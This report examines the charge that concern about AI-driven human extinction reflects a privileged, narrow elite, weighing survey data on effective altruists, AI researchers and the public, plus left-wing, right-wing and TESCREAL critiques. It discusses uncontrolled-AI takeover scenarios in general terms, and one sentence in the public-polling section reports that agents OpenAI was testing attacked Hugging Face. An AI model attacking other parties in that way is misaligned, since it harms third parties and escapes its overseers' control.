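# The "privileged techbros" objection to concern about existential risk, and how existential-risk communities handle criticism

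## What is the objection, and who makes it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid could cause either, and some people think an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control could too. Most of the present argument is about AI. The researchers, funders, online forums and activists who work on these dangers overlap a good deal in membership and funding, so this report calls them collectively the risk communities.

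Two networks supply many of the people and ideas in existential-risk work. The first, effective altruism, is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its co-founder, the philosopher William MacAskill, told Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that the basic question is how a person can do the most good with their time or money, and that the real disagreements start with what follows from asking it. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile account, dates the organised movement to February 2012, when MacAskill and three colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement first became known for supporting evidence-based charities for the world's poor, and later became a major source of money and staff for work on existential risk. The second network, the rationalist community, grew up around the forum LessWrong,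 cares about reasoning well, and took up risk from AI early. Many people in both networks are longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then.

AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. AI ethics is work on the social harms of AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Neither name is quite fair. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that a biased system used by the police is a safety matter for the people it harms, and that concern for future generations is itself an ethical view. They also think it is a caricature to describe the two groups as hostile camps, since both want regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and many people belong to neither. But they do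 find a real difference. People in AI safety generally think that if development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future.

The elite objection is that concern about existential risk reflects the position of a privileged few. It offers those who think the chance of extinction negligible an explanation for why so many clever people spend their careers on it. The colloquial version is that the people who fear extinction are "privileged techbros". That phrase has no obvious author, but similar phrases are easy to find. A columnist at the conservative site Townhall (2026), for example, warned policymakers against the speculative fiction of "Silicon Valley tech bros".

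### Five claims inside the charge

"It's just a worry for rich white men in tech" can mean several things, and people who say it often mean more than one of them. It helps to pull apart at least these:

1. The people who worry are demographically narrow: mostly white, male, affluent and from elite universities.
2. Their values shape what they count as a risk in the first place.
3. They gain from the worry, in money, status or influence.
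4. The worry hides harms that are already happening. (This is the distraction hypothesis.)
5. They take decisions that belong to everyone.

Bristow and colleagues compiled the complaints that AI ethics makes about AI safety, as part of the stereotype they want to dispel, and their list includes all of these in some form. It covers homogeneity and the blind spots that come with it; a suspect ideology, which some critics call TESCREAL; conflicts of interest among political advisers; the diversion of money and talent; and the shaping of policy to suit a narrow group. But the first complaint on the list is that the case for AI risk is bad. On this view, it rests on hype, on probabilities that nobody has evidence for, and on faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. That complaint is separate from the elite objection, because a faulty analogy is equally faulty whoever makes it.

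Even if all five claims are true, none of them can show on its own that the risk is unreal. The chance that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone depends on what such systems can do, what goals they develop, and what people do about it. None of the claims is about any of these things.

Some of them do bear on the evidence, though, specifically the part that consists of other people's opinions. Narrowness matters because a thousand people's agreement on an alarming conclusion is much weaker evidence if they went to the same universities and read the same blogs than if they reached it independently. There may also be considerations that none of them was well placed to see. Gain matters because a warning tells a listener very little if the person would have issued it whether or not they believed it. Both charges reduce the weight of a person's word, but they don't weaken an argument the person gives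 or an experiment that others can repeat. This is still a bigger concession to the critics than it may look, because most of the public has never studied the arguments and has little except people's word to go on.

Whether humanity has suffered a "drastic loss of prospects" depends partly on values, though whether everyone dies does not. Someone who thinks our descendants ought to settle the galaxy may regard a comfortable future confined to Earth as a catastrophe, and many other people would not. Values also determine how much weight to give a small chance of a huge loss compared with a certain but smaller one. So if the claim about values is true, it affects which outcomes count as existential risks and how much priority they deserve. It affects the probability of extinction only if people's values bias their estimates, which does happen, but a critic would need to show that it has happened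 here.

The distraction hypothesis is that concern about existential risk draws attention and money away from more urgent problems. Whether it does so is a separate question from whether the risk is real.

The claim about decisions concerns legitimacy, and critics make it in two versions that depend on opposite facts. One is that a small group is gambling with everybody's lives by building dangerous machines, which is a serious accusation only if the machines are dangerous. The other is that a small group is using an imaginary danger to take control of a useful technology, which is strongest as an accusation if the danger does not exist. A critic therefore cannot make both accusations at full strength.

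### From the left: whose threats count

The elite objection in its modern form goes back at least to June 2016, when Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings from figures such as Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this hand-wringing a distraction from discrimination that engineers were already building into machine-learning systems. In the essay's best-known passage, which Boing Boing reproduced, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and suggested that perhaps the biggest threat to them was an artificially intelligent apex predator. She argued that the threats had already arrived for people who face marginalisation or bias.

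As an example, Crawford noted that a face-recognition system that learns from photographs of mostly white people will do worse on everyone else. The most serious case in the part of her essay preserved by a repost from the New York Times (2016) came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had investigated software that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly flag white defendants as low-risk. The company that made it kept its formulas secret, so a defendant could do little to find out why.

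Three of the five claims appear here: the people who worry come from a narrow group, their position determines which threats look large to them, and their worry crowds out other people's problems. The apex-predator passage doesn't include an estimate of how likely the apex predator is. Crawford's "perhaps, for them" explains why one group might rank a threat above another, and the explanation would be fair even if the threat were real. An affluent person who is safe from biased sentencing software might be right that extinction is the main way AI could hurt him. His only mistake might be to assume that this settles what society should work on.

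The distraction claim can be made without the demographics. Four months later, in the *Nature* article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They make that case in the article's summary without mentioning anyone's race or wealth. Someone who finds "white guy problem" unfair or irrelevant still has to answer this argument.

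The dispute stayed fairly specialised until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues report that another group of researchers objected that the letter gave too much space to speculative dangers and too little to harms from the industry. An editorial in Nature made a similar argument later that year. Bristow and colleagues also quote a critic who put Crawford's point bluntly, saying that AI will probably not hurt the elites until it has hurt everybody else. This version of the objection grants, at least for the sake of argument, that extinction would harm everyone else on the planet.

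By 2026 the left's complaint had shifted somewhat towards money. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that effective altruism, especially in its longtermist form, comes very close to being a moral permission structure for the rich, in which a fortune becomes a step towards a more just future. Its main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had promised to give his money away and whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in fraud. The article acknowledges that this does not describe everyone in the movement, and that humbler effective altruists often fund worthwhile projects. The alleged gain is moral cover for wealth in general. A donor could get that cover by funding malaria nets as easily as by funding AI safety, so the argument better explains why billionaires like the movement than why its members fear AI.

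### From the right: a "doomsday cult"

On 16 September 2026, Fox News broadcast an interview with Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to governments and armed forces. In the passage that Townhall quotes, Sankar said that effective altruism is the dominant culture of the AI laboratories. He called it "a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" that has prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before AI "was a thing", and said its prophecies have no basis in technical reality. He said that a secular religion has taken over the researchers' minds, and that Americans should not mistake their warnings for brilliant technologists foreseeing immense risks.

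The chronology is off, since effective altruism did not exist in the early 2000s. Other people were already worrying about AI then, including some who later founded the rationalist community, and Sankar could fairly say that the worry is older than the systems it is now about. But it is hard to see why that should count against it. When people make a prediction before the evidence is in, they can be judged on how accurate it turns out to be.

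Sankar answered this in a later interview, on CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of "Face the Nation" for 11 October. He said that the doomsayers had been wrong about everything, having called an early OpenAI model too dangerous to release and predicted mass unemployment by now. This is the right sort of argument, because it concerns what happened, but it is weak. OpenAI did hold back the full version of its model GPT-2 in 2019, but mainly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, a far smaller harm than extinction. The Economist also reads the record differently. Its editorial, which the Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, credits effective altruists with repeated success in predicting the rapid progress of AI, and says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from the movement's blogs of years ago.

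In the CBS interview, Sankar used the religious charge to question how far people should trust Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic and who, Sankar said, gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity. Sankar said that people would be right to be quite panicked if they took Coxon for a technically informed person reporting on his work, but that they can weigh his critique against the facts once they understand that it is theological. This is a reasonable way to judge a witness, since Coxon's time in the laboratory adds less support than it seems to if he got his belief from a movement before he arrived. But Sankar cited no survey for his claims that America has roughly 2,000 AI researchers and that the vast majority share the effective altruist worldview. A survey also wouldn't show whether the worldview or the worry came first. Someone who concludes from the technical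 work that AI is dangerous may well end up among effective altruists, because they are the people who fund and discuss the problem.

Sankar also makes the claim about decisions. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that, in an essay for the online magazine The Free Press, he accused effective altruists of trying to wrest control of AI from ordinary Americans. He had made the claim about gain roughly a year earlier. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a 'Fundraising Shtick'* reports that he told the New York Times that Silicon Valley's doomerism was a way for laboratories to raise money by advertising the power of their products. In the same interview he said that secular technologists were filling a God-shaped hole with artificial general intelligence. These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that people don't believe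 their own warnings and the second that they believe them too strongly. Perhaps the companies exaggerate while their researchers believe, but then a listener needs to know whether a warning comes from a company or a researcher.

Palantir has interests too. Margaret Brennan, the CBS News interviewer, put it to Sankar that people who oppose guardrails have commercial motives. He replied by asking who was actually on the side of no guardrails, and said that he favoured regulating the uses of AI and holding companies liable for defective products. Anyone who discounts the laboratories' warnings because they have a stake in the outcome should discount a software executive's reassurances by the same amount.

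Sankar was one of several critics. In July 2026 an essay on Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026) page, first published in Compact, called effective altruism an ideology that holds sway over many Silicon Valley elites and attacked it for treating love of one's own child as an evolutionary defect. The New Republic recounts that the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The editorial in the Hindustan Times complains that such critics find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", meaning to attack the person rather than the argument. But it endorses much of the claim about decisions. Effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, and the editorial says many of them believe that only they can be trusted with AI, an idea it describes as alarming.

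The objection's targets have changed since 2016. Crawford was writing about people who gave warnings and attracted donations. Sankar is attacking people who work inside the companies that build the technology, some of whom help run those companies. Whether or not "cult" is a fair word for them, it has become more reasonable over those ten years to ask who put them in charge.

### From the inside

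People in the risk communities know the objection well, and some use it to explain why so few outsiders share their fears. They say that much public discussion of AI is about fairness, because the harms people can already point to, such as discriminatory sentencing software, are matters of fairness, and that to someone used to that discussion, a machine takeover sounds like science fiction by comfortable white engineers. The usual reply is that the objection is mistaken about who would be harmed, because in every serious version of the scenario an uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe for everyone, rich and poor.

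The argument that extinction would affect everyone seems to answer the suggestion that it is a rich man's problem. It is a weaker answer to Crawford. A defendant given the wrong risk score has already been harmed, while an AI takeover may never happen, and knowing that a takeover would affect everyone isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget between the two problems.

Other insiders, such as Coxon, accept that the danger is real and object to who is making the decisions. The Free Press Journal reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with humanity's safety. He and Sankar both think that a small group in the laboratories is deciding something that the public should decide. They disagree about whether the danger exists, and so about what the group is doing wrong.

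A gentler kind of inside criticism comes from Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI in the early 2010s and later came to doubt that he should have. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) attributes thoughtful people's sharp disagreement about existential risk to their training. Experts spend thousands of hours absorbing the intuitions of a subculture. Physicists and chemists get a feeling for how much destructive potential matter contains, and so find it plausible that someone will one day discover a cheap and simple recipe for catastrophe. Many economists lack that feeling, and Nielsen suspects this is why they are not worried by the subject. He adds that physicists, for their part, often have poor intuitions about scarcity. He also passes on the complaint that many people on his own side who expect superhuman AI to speed up science dramatically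 have done little science themselves, and underrate how much of it depends on slow observation of the world.

This resembles the narrowness claim, with expertise in place of race and wealth, but it applies equally to people who are not worried, whose belief would also come from a subculture. Nielsen still thinks it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. He recalls that when Szilard and Einstein approached President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they brought specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. He thinks such detail is hard to supply for superhuman AI. Any route to disaster that a person can describe today did not take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing enough warning would lead people to avert the disaster. And most people who could describe a workable path to extinction would sensibly keep it to themselves.

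If Nielsen is even partly right, his argument helps explain why the elite objection has so much influence on the debate, since people turn to asking who is talking when detailed arguments are scarce. A critic may still find his argument convenient, because it excuses people worried about existential risk from providing the detailed arguments that would settle the matter.

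## Who worries about human extinction?

The claim that the people who worry are mostly white, male, affluent and from elite universities should be the easiest part of the elite objection to check, because it only takes counting, but it is hard to decide whom to count. "The people who worry" could mean the risk communities, AI researchers in general, who are far more numerous and work all over the world, or everyone who tells a pollster that AI could destroy humanity. The makeup of one group doesn't establish the makeup of another, so critics who show that effective altruists are mostly white men and defenders who cite polls of worried Americans are describing different people.

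### The risk communities

Nobody has a membership list for the risk communities, so the evidence comes from voluntary surveys. The most useful is the Effective Altruism Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men and 26.3% women. Three-quarters were white, and the next largest group was Asian, at 10.3%. The median age was 31.

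The critics are right that the group is disproportionately male. It has more than two and a half men for every woman, and the ratio has barely changed since about 2018. *EA Survey 2024*, the report on the survey's geographical results, describes a similar imbalance across regions, so it isn't limited to California.

Race is harder to judge because the answer depends on the comparison group. About 58% of Americans are white and not Hispanic, and about 82% of people in England and Wales are white. A movement with its main hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area could be 75% white without being wildly different from those populations, though both hubs are much more mixed than that. The movement's white share has also fallen, from 83.4% in 2018. But it is still far whiter than humanity as a whole, whose survival the movement claims to care about.

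The word "elite" applies best to education. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university they had attended, nearly 80% named one in the world's top 200, and almost 30% named one in the top 25. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. This is partly because the movement has recruited heavily at such universities.

It is less clear whether ordinary members are affluent, because the organisers did not ask about income. Just over half of respondents had full-time jobs and nearly a quarter were students. Graduates of famous universities tend to become well paid, but a 31-year-old charity researcher is not privileged in the way a technology company founder is. "Techbro" also suggests a kind of politics that most respondents reject. About 70% placed themselves on the left, 4.5% on the right, and 7.3% called themselves libertarians.

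These figures cover only the people who answered the survey, and their number fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. The organisers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to take part, but they can't correct for this because nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement. The survey also covers effective altruists in general, not just those who fear extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, and that in 2024 more than a third of respondents rated climate change near the top. Someone who gives to malaria charities and never thinks about AI counts towards the 68.8% as much as someone who works on AI safety. The people who write the papers may be more male than the survey average, since men were more likely than women to say that research was their main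 route to having an impact. Women more often chose running organisations, community building and communication.

LessWrong's reader surveys also rely on self-selected respondents, and have had fewer of them in recent years. The surveys have generally found that LessWrong's readership is even more heavily male than the effective altruism community.

The people at the centre of these communities are also unusually worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The summit's attendees were already a select group, and these figures cover only those who agreed to make their answers public.

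### The donors

Far fewer people fund this work than contribute ideas to it. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated at the end of 2024 that their fortune supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is another of the biggest donors. Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly one too, until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

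Todd's estimate leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety, and it is becoming dated. People who have since grown rich at AI companies may have changed where the money comes from. Even so, the critics have a stronger case about money than about demographics, because a handful of people with technology fortunes have paid for most of the independent work in a field that concerns everyone's survival.

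Recruiting more women, or more people from poor countries, would not do much about this, because a field with one dominant donor depends on that donor's judgement whatever the race or sex of its staff. Researchers who want a grant know this. When several organisations in the field agree, readers therefore have reason to check whether the same donor funds them all.

### AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers are a better test of whether the worry extends beyond the people effective altruism recruits and pays. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at the top AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

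smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives the answers on extinction. Of the 1,580 respondents, 1,489 estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a permanent and severe weakening of humanity. Their mean was 18% and their median 10%, so at least half of them put the chance at one in ten or higher.

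*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the previous round, from October 2023, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. About half of them answered the most general version of the question, which covers human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

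The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but the mean rose by less than two percentage points and is probably a better guide to how far opinion moved. People favor round numbers when they estimate small probabilities, so the median can jump this far when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, a version of the question that mentioned humans' inability to control AI already had a median of 10%. The wording also combines two outcomes, so a researcher who expects machines to push people aside but leave them alive gives the same answer as one who expects everybody to die.

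The reliability of these numbers depends mostly on who replied. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 round replied, compared with 15% in 2023. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Self-selection can have large effects. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk asked their audience a version of the same question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

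AI Impacts has partly answered this concern. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for response bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but it doesn't show whether worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate the survey, and she partly blames the terseness of an earlier write-up.

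If every researcher who ignored the 2024 invitation would have answered zero, the median for everyone contacted would be zero, but the mean would still be a little under 2%. That is a remarkable figure for a profession to give for the chance that its own work ends in catastrophe. Some of the people who ignored the invitation must be worried too, so the true mean is presumably higher, though it could be well below 18%.

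Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts is part of the risk communities, so its questions come from people who already take the possibility seriously. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The wording made a big difference, but even the lower figure means that more than a third of respondents gave an answer most people would find alarming.

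Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, a news site outside the risk communities. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small to settle anything, and "major risk" is vaguer than extinction, but the result doesn't suggest that the worry disappears when an outside organisation runs the survey.

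Very few of these researchers predict doom. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Almost half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

AI researchers are not a cross-section of humanity. Most are men, nearly all are highly educated, and many are very well paid, so part of the demographic claim is true of them too. But the surveys do undermine Shyam Sankar's idea that the fear is the doctrine of a single cult. Most people who publish at AI conferences have presumably never been to an effective altruist meeting, and a large share of those who answer surveys hold a milder version of the same fear. Sankar could reply that the movement's ideas have spread well beyond its members,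 and they may well have. But if so many people outside the movement have considered the idea and found it at least somewhat plausible, it is unclear why calling it a cult's idea should count against it.

### The general public

Pollsters often asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026, but many of their questions had little to do with extinction. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. People might say that because they fear for their jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on one such poll, in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect American workers.

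When pollsters ask about human survival, most Americans also say they see a possible threat from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults a more demanding question for Yahoo News: how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought this somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI advancing beyond human control.

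A majority had already given the worried answer in the YouGov poll, eleven months before Quinnipiac published its results. In between, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. A critic could say that Quinnipiac's respondents were repeating what frightened insiders had just told them on the news, but that wouldn't explain the YouGov result. The critic can still point out that insiders' warnings had been in the news since 2023, and that few people would have come up with the idea by themselves. That may be so, and it is a reason not to treat millions of worried people as millions of independent witnesses, but it doesn't make them an elite.

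People outside the United States worry too. In mid-September 2026, the polling firm Public First questioned more than 2,000 people each in the United States, France, Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain for Politico. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account, reports that more than half of adults in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity, and that the share approached two-thirds in the first four countries. A Ukrainian account, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, puts the range at 55% to 65%, with between 22% and 33% seeing a very low risk or none. All six countries are rich and Western, so the poll can't settle whether fear of extinction is a luxury of the rich world. That would require figures from countries such as Nigeria or Bangladesh.

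In the United States, political differences are smaller than the public argument suggests. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, breaks down the American answers by 2024 vote. On both the right and the left, 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, of 2,051 adults, in which most worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans. Their views did not closely follow age or party.

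The elite objection is about sex, race and wealth, and Blaze Media noted that it had no breakdown of the Politico results by sex, age or income. But simple arithmetic answers much of the objection. White men make up roughly 30% of American adults. Even if all of them had told Quinnipiac they were concerned, more than half of the concerned would still have to be women or people of other races. The same reasoning applies to wealth, because any group small enough to be called an elite is too small to make up half a country.

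There are also reasons to expect white men to be less worried than average. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that women were less hopeful than men about AI's effect on the country, both among the American public and among AI experts. The question was about AI in general, not extinction, but the result fits the "white male effect", a pattern in which white men rate many hazards as less serious than other people do.

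### Worrying about it and putting it first

A poll answer that AI might destroy humanity is probably closer to an expression of unease than to an estimate of probability, so it would be a mistake to treat it as comparable to the researchers' percentages. Answering takes a few seconds and commits the respondent to nothing, and some of the answers are hard to take literally. The 17% of Americans who say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are, on paper, more pessimistic than most of the leaders who attended the 2026 summit, but it seems unlikely that one in six Americans is acting on that belief, for example by no longer saving for retirement. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, though people can find a product useful and still think it dangerous.

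Most people who worry about extinction don't think it is the most pressing danger from AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, Hoes and Gilardi found that respondents ranked those harms above existential ones. More than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey said that each of six other dangers warranted substantial or extreme concern, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality.

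Existential-risk communities are unusual in how highly they prioritize the risk from AI. Many people think that AI could end in catastrophe, but very few conclude that preventing it should come before almost everything else, and fewer still devote their careers or fortunes to it. A critic can fairly say that this ranking is characteristic of a small and highly educated group, most of them men, whose work depends on a few very rich donors. The polls don't show that the group's privilege produced the ranking, though. Its members may have thought about the question for longer than most people have time to.

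The demographic claim therefore largely describes the people who built and fund the field, but not the majority who share their worry. That majority also distrusts part of the technology elite. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

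## Do an elite's values shape which risks count as existential?

Members of the risk communities give extinction a much higher priority than most other people who fear it. Some critics attribute this to the members' values, which they think also determine which dangers the members call "existential". The best-known version of this argument traces those values to the eugenics movement. A stronger but less well-known version starts from the definition of existential risk.

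### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In 2024 they published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. They blame seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings. The Extropians of the 1990s were the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us, and cosmists hope to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

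The acronym began as a way to save space. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation transcribed in Truthdig, Torres explains that the same people kept appearing under several headings. Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

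The argument starts with the links between eugenics and transhumanism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. People in the first wave, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. People in the second wave, from the 1990s, hoped that genetic engineering and other new technology would improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Torres says that some first-wave eugenicists wondered why they should only perfect humanity when they might transcend it. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent British eugenicist, used it as the title of an essay.

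Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements still belong together because they share members, conferences and donors. They say that people such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have put tens of billions of dollars into them. They also claim that the prejudices of the first wave remain pervasive in these communities. They cite statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray (a writer notorious for his views on race and intelligence) and a general preoccupation with IQ. They argue that the movements also share a story about how history ends, in which AGI brings either paradise or the death of everyone. Gebru calls these two sides of the same coin, because in both cases the same people appoint themselves to save humanity.

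They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and that AI safety is part of that race rather than a check on it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability while it harms marginalised groups and centralises power. Gleiberman similarly argues in *Effective Altruism* that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She says its leaders made transhumanism respectable by turning its optimism about technology into talk of preventing disasters.

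Gebru and Torres recommend that engineers instead build systems with a well-defined purpose, arguing that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on any of the history. Many people in AI safety would accept it, since they fear that companies will release systems whose behaviour nobody can check in advance.

### Ancestry and content

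Rejecting a claim about AI because of who first took it seriously would be the genetic fallacy. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the ideas of correlation and regression, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who were also eugenicists, built much of the rest of modern statistics. Researchers now use their methods to expose racial bias in commercial software, and the origins of those methods don't make the findings less valid. Critics can use an idea's history to work out where it might contain an inherited prejudice, but they still have to show that the prejudice is there.

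The word "eugenics" can also mean very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) notes that it literally means "good birth", which most parents want, but that it is historically associated with forced sterilisation and the Nazi death camps. Transhumanism is eugenics in something like the literal sense. Torres calls it "liberal eugenics", as opposed to the old authoritarian kind, and doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. This doubt is a serious objection to genetic enhancement, but it has little to do with whether people can keep control of a machine.

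The charge of prejudice is different because it concerns living people. If members of the risk communities rank human beings by intelligence, they may be slow to notice harm to those they rank low. But Gebru and Torres worked from journalism, histories and the movement's own writings. Shocking statements by prominent people can't show how common an attitude is among thousands of others, and it would take a survey to find out.

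The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label is useful to outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly influence the future, and that our descendants should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But it is a mistake to assume that everyone in a conversation believes its premises. It is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

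Torres's own account of the bundle raises a further difficulty. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres divides its members into accelerationists and "doomers", and says that they share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. The risk communities and their critics disagree about that same likelihood. If people with the same values reach opposite estimates, the values alone don't produce the high ones. The shared ideology may explain why both camps find AGI so absorbing, and perhaps why they were willing to think about it when other people ridiculed the idea.

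Torres also has a moral worry, which came from reading about utopian movements that turned violent. People who expect paradise and think that good ends justify the means may decide that any act is permissible. Brennan answers that Torres has found extreme thought experiments but very little extreme behaviour. Every social movement does much of what Torres complains about, such as raising money, taking part in government and cultivating influential people. Brennan is less convincing about Sam Bankman-Fried, saying only that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud and that every large movement contains some wrongdoers. Neither point rules out that the movement's way of reasoning contributed to the fraud.

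Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten us within thirty years worry about AI, others worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which outcomes are worst.

### What AI safety researchers study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions to learn how people in AI safety form and spread their views. They concluded that AI safety is an "epistemic community", a network whose members share methods, funders, and commitments about catastrophic risk. This kind of research can explain how a belief spreads, but it can't establish whether the belief is true, since climate scientists also share methods and funders. The study's more useful observation is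 that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines the word.

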